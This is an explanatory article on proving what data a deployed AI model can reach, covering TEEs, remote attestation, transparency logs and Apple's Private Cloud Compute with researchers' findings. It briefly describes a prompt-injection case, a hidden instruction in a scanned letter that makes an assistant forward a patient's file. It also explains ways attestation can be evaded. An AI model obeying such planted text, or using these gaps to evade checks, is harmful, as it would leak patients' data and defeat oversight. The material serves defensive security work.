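# Proving What Data a Deployed AI Model Can and Cannot Reach

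## Four promises about a model's data access, and the tools for checking them

Companies that run AI models as online services take in large amounts of confidential text, from medical notes to unreleased source code, and they usually promise to limit what happens to it. Customers have mostly had to trust those promises. Confidential computing, remote attestation and tamper-evident logs are computer security techniques that let outsiders check some of these promises, using evidence the company could not easily forge. That evidence proves much more about some promises than others.

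Take an invented example. A hospital gives its doctors an AI assistant that a software company runs on rented cloud servers. A doctor types a question about a patient. The assistant looks up the patient's records, writes an answer and can send a referral letter to another clinic. The software company has made the hospital four promises:

1. The company's staff cannot read what the doctors type.
2. The company keeps nothing once the assistant has answered.
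3. The model can reach only the patient records on an agreed list.
4. The assistant sends data only to recipients on an agreed list.

The operator is the company that runs the service and makes the promises. The verifier is the hospital, which wants to check them. In other settings, the verifier might be a user's phone, an auditor, a regulator or a member of the public.

The hospital has to check a different part of the system for each promise. To find out whether staff can read prompts, it has to look at the server's working memory. Encryption already protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a model computes on readable text. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) states that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the model's weights, because homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is not yet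 practical at this scale. The patient's notes therefore have to be in some machine's memory as plain text. On an ordinary cloud server, the cloud company can read that memory without restriction, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The operator's administrators can often do the same through remote logins and debugging tools.

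The promise to keep nothing covers every place the software can write to, including the main database and places that are easier to forget, such as error logs, crash reports, backups and the caches that speed up answers to repeated questions. This promise is hard to check because copying a file leaves no mark on the original.

To check the list of permitted records, the hospital would inspect the software around the model. A language model only produces text, which may include a request to fetch a record, and a separate program carries out the request. If that program has a password to the whole records database, the agreed list is only an instruction that the model may or may not follow. The hospital would therefore want to see the program's credentials and the database's access rules. To check the promise about recipients, it would inspect every route by which data could leave: the e-mail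 tool, the network connections, and the outside monitoring service to which the software reports faults. Nobody in the hospital may have thought of that service as a recipient.

### Contracts, restrictions and evidence

A contract clause lets the hospital sue if an employee of the operator opens a file, but it does not prevent this, and the hospital may never learn that it happened. A technical restriction, such as removing remote logins from the server, does stop the employee. But the hospital still has only the operator's word that the restriction exists and has stayed in place. To verify this, the hospital needs evidence from a source the operator does not control.

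Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its cloud servers, so that its own staff have no means of accessing customer data, and it wrote the same guarantee into its service terms. Outsiders can hardly verify such a design themselves, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, so a third party verified it. That is better than a promise alone, but customers still have to trust that the reviewer was competent and that nothing has changed since the review.

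A restriction on data access can be in place without being verifiable. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes three levels of adoption. At the lowest, a company turns on hardware isolation for its servers and changes nothing else. This protects memory from administrators, but no other system checks that the isolation is on before sending sensitive data, so a misconfigured or outdated machine still receives it. The consortium does not count this level as confidential computing. Documentation has a similar weakness. A model card is a developer's description of a model, its training data and its intended use. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that the card carries no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

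### Preventing an access and detecting it

A firewall that blocks every address not on the agreed list prevents the assistant from writing to the wrong clinic. An access log, which records who or what read which data and when, only lets the hospital discover afterwards that somebody read a file.

Detection therefore works only if somebody reads the log, the log contains every event it is supposed to contain (a property known as completeness), and discovering the harm can still help, which is doubtful for a leaked diagnosis. Hospitals rely on detection anyway because they often cannot write the access rule in advance. A doctor in an emergency department may need any patient's record at any moment, and someone could die if a strict list blocked access, so it is better to let the doctor in and review the access afterward. Logs also reveal failures of prevention, which can otherwise go unnoticed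 for months.

The two approaches can conflict. A log detailed enough to show what the doctors asked is itself a stored copy of their questions, so it breaks the promise to keep nothing. The Confidential Computing Consortium reports the same tension in engineering. At its strictest level, operators restrict logging and monitoring data to reduce the risk of leaks, which may make the service harder to keep running.

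### Hashes, signatures and isolated hardware

Nearly all the checking tools use a few building blocks. The simplest is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits (32 bytes). The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. If two parties' hashes match, they can therefore be confident that they hold the same software, even if it is a gigabyte long. However, a hash does not hide data that someone can guess. If the hashed data is an eight-digit patient number, a laptop can find it by hashing all hundred million possibilities and comparing the results.

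A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signature doesn't prove that the message is true. A certificate is a signed message stating that a given public key belongs to a given company or device. Certificates can form a chain. For example, a manufacturer certifies a factory's key, and the factory certifies a chip's key. A verifier who knows only the manufacturer's public key can then check the chip's signature.

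Signatures are only as secure as the mathematics they rely on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. But they named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signature schemes in today's servers are at risk. A company can replace a website's cryptography in weeks, but replacing a scheme that depends on keys and circuits inside a processor may mean buying new processors.

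The trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses the memory problem. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs there. ANSSI describes its operation in three steps. The processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that program. The program works on the decrypted data inside the isolated area. The processor then encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. An administrator who copies the server's memory therefore gets scrambled bytes. Early designs protected a single program that had to be split into trusted and untrusted parts, so existing software was laborious to adapt. Most newer designs protect a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual computer running inside a TEE.

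Large AI models run mainly on separate accelerator chips, so the protected area has to cover both the main processor and the accelerator. Nvidia's H100 chips, for example, support a TEE of their own. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, data travels encrypted from the main processor's TEE to the accelerator's. The accelerator turns off its debugging and performance-measuring features while it works, since those could leak what it is processing.

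A TEE is of little use if nobody knows what is running inside it. The measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint, in practice one or more hashes, of the software and settings loaded into the TEE. Larger systems start in stages, and each stage measures the next before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a device whose permanent built-in code measures the bootloader, a small program that then measures the core of the operating system before handing over control. The bootloader must have no way of altering the record about itself, or a tampered one could hide the tampering.

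Nothing measures the first stage in this sequence, and no other key certifies the last key in the chain of certificates. Everything else depends on this unchecked component or key and the company behind it, which are called the root of trust. For the hospital, that company is likely to be a processor maker such as Intel, AMD or Arm. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice one makes about it. Cryptography can carry evidence of trustworthiness from the chip to the hospital, but the hospital must still choose whether to believe the chip's manufacturer.

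### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation combines these pieces. The hardware signs a statement of which measurement is running, and others can check that statement remotely. One use that Birkholz and colleagues describe is very close to the hospital's, with a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a machine unless it knows the machine is in a good state. Suppose all of the hospital's prompts must pass through a small gateway program on its own network. Before the gateway sends anything, the following happens.

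1. The gateway picks a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it to the operator's server as a challenge.
2. The TEE hardware on the server prepares a report. It contains the measurement, the processor's model and firmware version, the nonce, and a public key. The software inside the TEE has just generated that key, and the private half never leaves the TEE.
3. The processor signs the report with a key that its hardware protects.
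4. The gateway checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate, of which it already has a copy.
5. The gateway compares the report with what it expects. The nonce must be the one it just sent, the firmware must include the current security fixes, and the measurement must equal the expected value for the approved software.
6. The gateway releases the patient's data, encrypted so that only the private key inside the TEE can unlock it.

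Omitting any of these checks would give the operator a way to cheat. Without the nonce, it could save a valid report, install different software and then replay the old report. Without the certificate chain, it could write a program that imitates a TEE and signs reports with a key the operator generated. If the gateway didn't compare measurements, a genuine TEE running spyware would pass.

The key inside the report is the least obvious safeguard. An operator might run the expected code on one machine just to produce good reports, and receive the prompts on another. ANSSI notes that evidence of a genuine TEE shows only that one exists somewhere, not that the code of interest is running in it. Encrypting the data to a key from the report protects it from this substitution, because the second machine cannot decrypt what it receives. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing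 the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the verifier's task to checking the signature chain, the measurement and the nonce. Those checks are enough to establish what started up, but a verifier who is about to hand over secrets also needs the key.

In a common variant, the hospital's records are already stored in encrypted form on the cloud company's disks, and a key server replaces the gateway. It gives the TEE the decryption key only after a successful attestation. The operator cannot put the key in the software beforehand, because the software sits unencrypted on the disk until it starts, and anyone with access could read the key. Cloud companies often offer to run the key server themselves, but ANSSI concludes that a customer who accepts is back to trusting the cloud company. The checks are also fiddly, and a hospital that pays a verification service to do them has to trust that service's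 answer.

### Transparency logs and the eight-entry tree

The hospital has to get the expected measurement that the gateway compares against. If the operator sends it by e-mail, the operator could send this one hospital the measurement of a special version that copies prompts, and the gateway would find a match.

A transparency log makes this hard to do unnoticed. It is a public, append-only record designed so that anyone can detect whether an entry has been removed or altered. Such logs are mainly used on the web, where companies called certification authorities issue the certificates that identify websites, and sometimes issue one to the wrong party. The blog Educated Guesswork describes the remedy: the authority publishes every certificate, website owners check the list for any they do not recognise, and browsers accept a certificate only if it is on the list. For the hospital, the operator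 would publish the measurement of every software version it runs, researchers would examine the versions, and the gateway would reject any measurement missing from the log.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) says that its logs let the people affected detect a wrongly issued certificate, but do not prevent one from being issued. The gateway's refusal does add some prevention, because an operator who wants to run a spying version must first publish its fingerprint, which then stays public for anyone to find.

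A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets the gateway check an entry without downloading the whole log. Suppose the log has eight entries, e1 to e8, each the measurement of one software version.

```
                      root
                /              \
           h1-4                  h5-8
          /    \                /    \
      h1-2      h3-4        h5-6      h7-8
      /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
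    h1    h2  h3    h4    h5    h6  h7    h8
    |     |   |     |     |     |   |     |
    e1    e2  e3    e4    e5    e6  e7    e8
```

The log hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, so that h3-4 is the hash of h3 and h4 combined, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root, so the root is a fingerprint of the whole log. The log operator signs the root, and transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes the signed root as a commitment that makes misbehaviour undeniable. If the operator later publishes a different history, the root it signed earlier is evidence of the change.

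Now suppose the hospital's server reports the measurement e3, and the gateway wants proof that e3 is in the log. The gateway has the signed root and asks for an inclusion proof. The log sends three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The gateway then does the following sums itself:

- It hashes e3 to get h3.
- It hashes h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
- It hashes h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
- It hashes h1-4 with h5-8 and compares the result with the signed root.

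If the two match, e3 is in the log. To fake a match for a missing entry, the operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which a sound hash function makes practically impossible. Before hashing, Laurie and colleagues also add one marker byte to the front of each entry and a different one to the front of each joined pair, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

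The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each new level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log of eight entries therefore needs three hashes, and a log of a million needs about twenty, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. In general, the longest proof for *n* entries contains log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. At 32 bytes each, twenty hashes take up 640 bytes, while the hashes of all million entries take up 32 megabytes.

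The same tree yields a consistency proof, which shows that the log has only grown. If the gateway saved the root when the log had four entries, it saved h1-4. Once the log has eight entries, the gateway needs only h5-8 from it. If hashing h1-4 and h5-8 together gives the current root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. This works only for verifiers who keep old roots. If customers haven't kept any, the operator could falsify an entry and rebuild the entire tree without their detecting it.

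A log could also present a split view, showing different versions of itself to different readers. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem to other mechanisms. A newer draft for web certificates, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), includes such a mechanism. Outside parties check the log and sign its state, and the certificate carries their signatures together with the inclusion proof.

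This arithmetic does not make a log entry harmless. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that the operator runs the log correctly from checking that its entries are safe to rely on. It warns that people who have done some of the checks tend to believe they have done them all.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the code, but someone has to read that code to check whether it does what the operator promised. An operator could write a program that saves every prompt to a disk outside the TEE, start it in a genuine TEE, publish its measurement in a log and still pass every step of the attestation.

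That reader needs the source code and a reproducible build, which is a way of compiling the source so that anyone gets exactly the same program and measurement. Otherwise the operator could publish one program and run another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this inspection as an optional requirement. It would let the data's owner confirm that the software does not save, copy or log the data in a way that allows later access. Without it, the system may still be confidential, but the hospital has to trust whoever supplied the model software. Making the inspection optional therefore seems too lenient when the promise is to keep no data.

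Bicakci makes the same distinction for a public agency that uses an AI model to help score grant applications. Attestation can show which model, scoring rules and input produced a score without revealing the model to applicants, but it cannot show that the score was fair.

The measurement may also cover less than a customer assumes. On the TEEs now in common use, software can load more code into memory after launch, and the hardware does not measure it. The usual remedy is for each piece of code to verify the next before running it. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud company's confidential virtual machines let a customer audit that whole sequence, partly because the companies supply some of the earliest code and often do not release it for review. At the middle level described by the Confidential Computing Consortium, systems measure the virtual machine but not the applications inside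 it, so many machines doing different work report identical measurements. Even at the strictest level, the measurement mostly describes the moment of launch. If an attacker later breaks into the running program, the next report will still look normal. Attestation can, however, shut out a version of the code once people know it is vulnerable.

Otsuka and colleagues observe that an AI agent can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what the agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An attacker might hide an instruction in a scanned letter, in white text on a white page, to make the assistant forward the patient's file. The measurement would not change. The lists of permitted records and recipients therefore belong in ordinary software around the model, which blocks a forbidden request whatever led the model to make it. If that software and its lists are part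 of the measurement, the hospital can verify them. If the operator can edit the lists while the system runs, or keeps them on another server, the attestation does not cover them. The hospital's evidence also does not cover what a permitted clinic does with the referral letter after receiving it.

TEEs are best suited to the promise that staff cannot read prompts, but their makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim, and the cloud company has physical possession of the machines. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the protections in other ways. ANSSI values TEEs as an extra layer of defence but advises customers not to rely on them against a provider they consider hostile.

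The agency is even more critical of "confidential services", which are cloud services that the provider runs inside TEEs for many customers. It thinks a user can never meaningfully attest one, because the provider controls all the software. That is largely true of ordinary commercial services, but it looks too strong as a general rule. A provider could publish the software, log every measurement and build the user's device to send data only to software whose measurement is in the log.

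## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a phone that checks the server first

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024. It handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones, tablets and computers, when they are too demanding for the device. Every phone attests the servers before using them. It requests evidence of what software they are running and sends the user's request only if that software appears in a public log. A year after the launch, ANSSI argued that users can never meaningfully attest a provider's confidential service. Apple operates PCC and also makes the phones that ordinarily verify it.

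The device decides in the background whether to send a request to PCC. It doesn't tell the user, and it has no setting that restricts it to local models. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the features on a Mac and found that it proofread a text locally but used PCC to summarise the same text or an e-mail. The protections on the server therefore matter even to people who have never heard of PCC.

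### Why outsiders cannot check an ordinary cloud service

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2024 post announcing the design, begins by explaining that a large model needs readable text, so the provider cannot use end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message unreadable to the company that carries it. Apple then describes what goes wrong when a provider relies on conventional security instead.

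A provider may truthfully say that it does not log prompts, then release a new version of its software whose extra logging accidentally captures them, and no outside researcher could notice. Prompts can also be logged by accident at a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests over many servers. Load balancers often decrypt requests as they arrive, and one might record thousands of them while engineers are troubleshooting.

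Even if a service used only open-source software, a phone had no widely deployed way to confirm that the server was running that software unmodified.

The last difficulty is that administrators can reach users' data. During an outage, they log in through a remote shell, a program for typing commands on a distant server. A company can control who logs in, but it is very hard to limit what they do after that. An administrator rescuing data from a failing server may copy users' data along with it. Criminals also steal administrators' passwords to get the same access.

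Almost all of these examples involve accidents or theft, not a dishonest provider. PCC protects against accidents and theft much better than it protects against Apple itself.

### The five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system:

1. **Stateless computation.** The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, not even in logs or for debugging. Apple's staff cannot see the data, even during processing.
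2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical limits uphold the promises, and the promises do not depend on components that are hard to analyse, such as a load balancer that can read requests.
3. **No privileged runtime access.** Staff have no interface for bypassing the protections, even in an emergency, and no way to create one by loading more software.
4. **Non-targetability.** An attacker cannot go after a chosen user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system, which is more likely to be noticed.
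5. **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers can check the promises against the software, and can check that the servers are running the software they examined.

Stateless computation combines two of the promises made to the hospital, that staff cannot read the data and that the company does not keep it. The original design also keeps the list of permitted sources simple, because the server has no store of users' records to search. Apple contrasts this with the usual cloud service, where every server holds credentials for the entire database and a break-in at one server exposes every user's data. A PCC server receives the prompt and whatever context the phone attached, so the phone controls which e-mails or contacts the model may see.

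Non-targetability is the most unusual of the five. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the announcement within days, before Apple had released any code. Its review, *PCC*, calls non-targetability an interesting idea that nobody had applied to machine learning before.

### One request, from the phone to the answer

Suppose a user asks an iPhone to summarise a long e-mail about a medical test. The phone has already proved to Apple's identity service that it is an eligible device, received a long-lived token, and exchanged that token for a batch of one-time tokens, each meant for a single request. The following sequence combines the accounts by Apple and by Dittmar and colleagues.

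1. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the phone's network address but cannot read the request. Apple's servers receive the request but see only the relay's address.
2. Apple's load balancer offers the phone a small subset of servers that are likely to be free. It knows which model the phone needs, but has nothing that identifies the user.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and compares the attested measurements with the public log. It discards any server that fails.
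4. The phone encrypts the request, and then encrypts the key to it so that only the remaining servers can recover it.
5. The encrypted request travels through the relay with a one-time token attached on the outside. A gateway checks the token without being able to open the request.
6. A server decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token inside, runs the model and returns the summary.
7. The server deletes the e-mail and the summary.

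The tokens must prove that a phone may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. An ordinary signed token would let Apple identify the user, because Apple could record who received it and recognise it later. Apple instead uses blind signatures, in which the signer never sees what it signs. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, a write-up of a 2025 talk by the security entrepreneur Jonathan Mortensen, compares this to an arcade, where machines accept coins that don't show who bought them.

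The arithmetic works even with very small numbers. Suppose Apple publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. These are chosen so that if you raise a number to the power 3, keep only the remainder after dividing by 33, and then do the same to the result with the power 7, you get the original number back.

- The phone picks 5 as its token and 2 as a random disguise. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to Apple.
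- Apple signs by raising 7 to its secret power. 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28, and Apple sends that back.
- The phone divides 28 by its disguise, 2, and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5.
- Later, the phone presents 5 and 14 anonymously. The gateway checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, which it does.

Apple saw 7 and 28 when it issued the token, and it sees 5 and 14 when the phone uses it. Apple cannot connect the two pairs from its records, because for any token there is some disguise that would have produced the 7. In general, for a token *m*, a disguise *r*, a public power *e* and a secret power *d*, the signer computes (*m* · *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r*, and dividing by *r* leaves the signature *m*ᵈ. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

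The relay does the same for the network address, but it relies on an agreement between companies rather than on mathematics. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* names the relay operators as Fastly and Cloudflare. If they colluded with Apple, the companies could identify the user behind a request and steer that user to a compromised server.

### No shell, no general log, no old disk keys

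Encryption protects the e-mail on its way to the server, but the server then decrypts it. Whether anyone can read or keep it depends on what else the server can do. Apple restricts the entire machine, rather than isolating one part of it as a TEE does. The machine runs a cut-down operating system based on those of the iPhone and Mac.

The system has no remote shell or debugging tools, so an engineer cannot log in to read a prompt during an outage. The engineer cannot add a tool either, because the server runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, loads that list, and nobody can change the list while the server is running. Programs also cannot generate new machine code as they run, a technique that much machine learning software uses for speed. Trail of Bits calls this technique a steady source of vulnerabilities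 and approves of Apple's decision to avoid it.

Removing general-purpose logging protects against a more ordinary mistake, which is saving users' prompts in a log. On most servers, any program can write any text to a log, so a programmer chasing a fault can easily do this. A PCC server can send out only log entries and statistics whose format Apple specified and reviewed beforehand. Because the log is one of the few routes by which data could leave, this restriction supports the promise about who receives data as well as the promise to keep none. The strength of the protection depends on what the permitted fields contain, and Trail of Bits said in 2024 that outsiders could not judge this until Apple released the list. It also said that with so little data coming back, Apple's engineers may fail to notice when users' requests have drifted away from what the model was trained on and its answers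 are getting worse.

Each time a server restarts, the Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the disk that holds working data, and it never saves the old ones. Anything left on the disk is still there after a restart, but nobody can decrypt it. This is a good answer to the problem that nobody can prove a file is gone, because researchers only need to establish that the keys are random and that the Secure Enclave does not keep them. They can do that without finding every stray cache or crash report.

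However, this protection begins only at the next restart. Until then, the server relies on its software to delete each request after answering it, and it periodically discards the areas of memory that held user data in case any remains. Dittmar and colleagues note that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget what it has processed. New disk keys also don't protect copies that have already left the machine. Confidence that the server keeps nothing therefore depends on someone inspecting its software.

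Trail of Bits warned that the promise would fail if Apple ever used PCC to train models, because a trained model retains traces of its training data. Apple's announcement mentions only answering requests. The service has also become more complicated, which could weaken the promise. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, has a copy of the 2026 table of contents of Apple's PCC security guide. It lists an agent that holds conversations and uses tools "with bounded cross-request state", so some information now passes from one request to the next. Keeping a limited amount for a limited time may be reasonable, but researchers then have to check the limit, which is harder than checking that nothing is kept.

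### What researchers receive

In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* made the research materials public, after some auditors and selected researchers had used them for several weeks. The materials support different conclusions.

The transparency log contains the measurements of all code that runs on the servers. A researcher can use the log to count the releases and check that Apple has not removed any, but cannot see from it what a release does.

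The binaries are the programs in the form that the servers run. A researcher can compute a binary's measurement, find it in the log, and know that phones will accept a server running that software. This step doesn't require a reproducible build, because Apple publishes the same binaries that the server measures. Apple included two low-level components unencrypted, a bootloader and the Secure Enclave's operating system, which it had not done for any earlier product. But binaries are slow and difficult to read, and Dittmar and colleagues complain that Apple has also removed the function names.

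Source code is much easier to read than binaries, and Apple has published some of it under a restrictive licence. The published parts include the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the check, and the program that filters a server's logs. The log filter's source partly answers the question Trail of Bits raised. But because there is no reproducible build, outsiders can't confirm that the published source matches what Apple shipped, so they still have to examine the binaries.

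The virtual research environment lets anyone with a recent Mac and 16 gigabytes of memory run a PCC release in a virtual machine, send it test requests, and watch what it writes and sends. Most of the software is the same as on the real servers, but Apple adapted the startup process and the core of the operating system, and the models are only for demonstration. This is the best tool for testing whether a release deletes or leaks data, though it cannot show anything about the hardware in Apple's data centres.

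Finally, Apple pays for reports of flaws. The maximum reward is $1 million for an attack that lets an outsider run any code with any permissions, $250,000 for remotely accessing a user's request data, and $100,000 for running code that the attestation does not cover. Rewards give skilled people a reason to look for flaws, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety unless Apple deals with reports promptly. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Apple limited the number of open reports after people sent in large numbers of unchecked AI findings. Researchers at Bynario said the new policy had delayed their reports of dozens of vulnerabilities, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). The best-known of these was in macOS, but the same reward programme also covers PCC.

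#### The 90-day gap

Apple must publish each binary within 90 days of the release entering the log, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. If a release enters the log on 1 March, phones can start sending data that day to servers running it, but the binary may not appear until 30 May. Until then, outsiders have only a hash, and cannot tell from it whether the release deletes prompts or copies them. Apple might have replaced the release by the time outsiders can read the binary.

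The log still has some value during the gap because Apple cannot remove the entry unnoticed, which commits it to a particular piece of software that it must later show. If the binary never appeared, researchers would see an entry with nothing to match it. The phone enforces the rule that a release must be in the log. By Apple's description, however, it does not check that anyone has been able to examine the release, so publication within 90 days remains a promise by the company. Researchers can therefore detect a problem in a new release only after the fact, and a user whose medical e-mail went through a bad release in March would learn of it in June at the earliest.

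### What outsiders have found

Dittmar and colleagues, mostly at German universities, published the first outside analysis of how Apple's devices use PCC. They turned off the security protections on a Mac to watch the data passing between Apple's programs, then confirmed that a research iPhone worked the same way. Their main finding was that the devices follow the published protocol, including checking the server's attestation before sending a request.

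The token checks were less reliable. When the researchers saved a "one-time" token and restored it after each use, it worked two to five times before PCC refused it. They also combined long-lived tokens from one Mac with one-time tokens from another, and the requests still succeeded, although Apple's documentation said that the servers verify that the two belong together. The server also accepted a long-lived token after they overwrote its signature with zeros.

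These failures mostly let people use more of the service than they should, which affects Apple more than its users. Another finding affects users' privacy directly. Each one-time token contains a hash, computed with the standard SHA256 function from the device's long-lived token and a random value. The server that processes a request receives the hash, the long-lived token and the random value, which together can be used to link requests from the same device. The server does not receive the owner's name, but someone who controlled it could collect a series of linked requests, and the contents of a few e-mails are often enough to identify a person. Apple limits this risk by giving the three values only to the server that processes the request.

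The missing signature check may be the most important result for anyone relying on the published materials. Apple's source code contains the check, but the running service did not appear to use it, so someone who had read the code carefully would have reached the wrong conclusion about the live system. Dittmar and colleagues do not know why the check was off. One possible explanation is a setting that changes a server's behaviour while it runs, since the contents list of Apple's guide refers to such settings. The researchers told Apple about all of these problems before publication. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

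They also tested whether PCC's answers depend on a user's earlier requests, and found that they do not. This is good evidence that the model does not use or learn from those requests. They suggest that such a result could prove Apple's privacy claims, but that goes too far, because a server that copied every prompt to a hidden disk and never read the copies would have passed the same test.

A second discovery showed that an attestation can miss something important. Drinor Selmanaj, founder and technology chief of the security company Sentry (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026), found a flaw in how a PCC server unpacks software while starting up, and describes it in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). A specially made package could leave extra files in a writable part of the disk, and those files stayed in place when the server began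 normal operation.

Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* explains that the attestation covered the approved software but not these files, even though the files could change how the software behaved. A tampered server could therefore look identical to a clean one. In the demonstration, Selmanaj planted a settings file that sent the server's monitoring data to an outside address. The data revealed which app had made a request and how long the prompt was, among other details. The published description mentions only such metadata, not the text of the prompts.

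So the phone's check would have succeeded while data went to a recipient that nobody had approved. Selmanaj worked entirely in the virtual research environment, and there is no sign that anyone used the flaw against real users. Apple fixed it and paid $150,000. The case is good evidence that the research programme works, since an outsider found a serious flaw with the tools Apple provides. It also shows that the guarantee depends on what is measured. Apple had written that the attestation includes all code on the server, which can be true even if it leaves out a settings file that makes approved code do something harmful.

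### Apple as its own root of trust

Apple designs the server's chips, signs its software and issues the certificates that make a server's attestation believable. Apple, or someone who had taken control of its certificate system, could therefore use an ordinary computer to read users' requests. They could create a key on that computer, issue a certificate that falsely identifies it as a genuine PCC server's key, and use the key to sign an attestation containing the measurement of a legitimate published release. The phone would find that measurement in the log and send the data. Researchers studying the published release would not learn that this computer was running different software.

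The main objection to the design is that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple, in the words of Trail of Bits, "effectively owns the attestation keys". Trail of Bits otherwise calls Apple's work excellent. Mortensen adds in the talk that the evidence would also be worthless if Apple had generated the keys badly, for example by giving every server the same one. Mortensen, whose company sells a similar service, presents this only as a hypothetical failure.

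The first of Apple's two replies concerns how a server gets its certificate. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, then seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again and compare data from independent sources while an observer from outside Apple watches. Apple says it aims to make a large-scale hardware attack extremely expensive and likely to be discovered.

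There is some outside evidence that Apple does this. An accounting firm examined the process for a report that Apple (2026) published, and judged the controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026. People from three separate Apple teams must take part before a server can receive a certificate, and each server has to pass five checks. The procedure also tests whether the certificate equipment has issued anything outside the sessions these teams attend. To forge a certificate of the kind described above, several people would therefore have to cooperate, or someone would have to find a way around the equipment. An earlier report from Apple (2025) covers July 2024 to July 2025.

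The audit covers only how servers enter service, and the auditor expressly gives no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services. Some of the servers are in buildings owned by three other companies, where the auditor did not test physical security. A notice at the start of the report restricts its use to Apple's management, members of Apple's security research device programme, and Apple's business customers. Anyone else, including ordinary iPhone users, may read the report but "may not rely on" it, and the auditor accepts no responsibility to them.

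The other reply is non-targetability, which accepts that an attacker might compromise a few servers and tries to make them less useful. An invented example shows by how much. Suppose PCC has 10,000 servers, one of them is compromised, and each phone encrypts its request to ten servers chosen at random. The compromised server can decrypt one request in a thousand. For a user who sends *q* requests, the chance that it can decrypt at least one is

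1 − (1 − 10/10,000)^*q*

With 20 requests a day, the chance is about 2% on the first day and about 45% after 30 days. This is a great improvement on a conventional service, where an attacker who breaks into the right server can read a chosen person's data immediately. Non-targetability makes an attack on a particular person slow and unreliable, and an attacker who wants that person's data quickly has to compromise many servers, which is easier to notice. Non-targetability does not protect other people whose requests reach the compromised server in the meantime.

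Random selection also helps against undiscovered hardware flaws. Trail of Bits had earlier found a flaw called LeftoverLocals that let one program recover another's AI output from a graphics chip's memory, and some of Apple's chips were still affected in June 2024. To exploit a similar flaw in PCC, an attacker would have to share a server with the victim but cannot choose which server the victim gets.

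All of this assumes that servers are chosen at random, but Apple operates the load balancer that chooses them. Apple says outsiders can check the choices statistically, since a load balancer that favoured a compromised server would produce an uneven pattern. Trail of Bits doubts that this would catch an attacker who controlled both the load balancer and a server, because such an attacker could probably fake the statistics too, unless somebody measured the traffic on the network itself. Even a dishonest load balancer cannot pick out one user unless it learns who is asking, so this protection depends on the relay companies.

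Non-targetability is therefore a strong defence against a thief, a rogue engineer or a small group in a data centre, but a weaker one against Apple as a company. Apple would not need a forged server, because it writes the phone software that checks the server and could release an update that skips the check. Sending that update to every iPhone would risk discovery, because researchers reverse-engineer Apple's software, as Dittmar and colleagues did. But they had to work from binaries and studied particular versions on a few devices.

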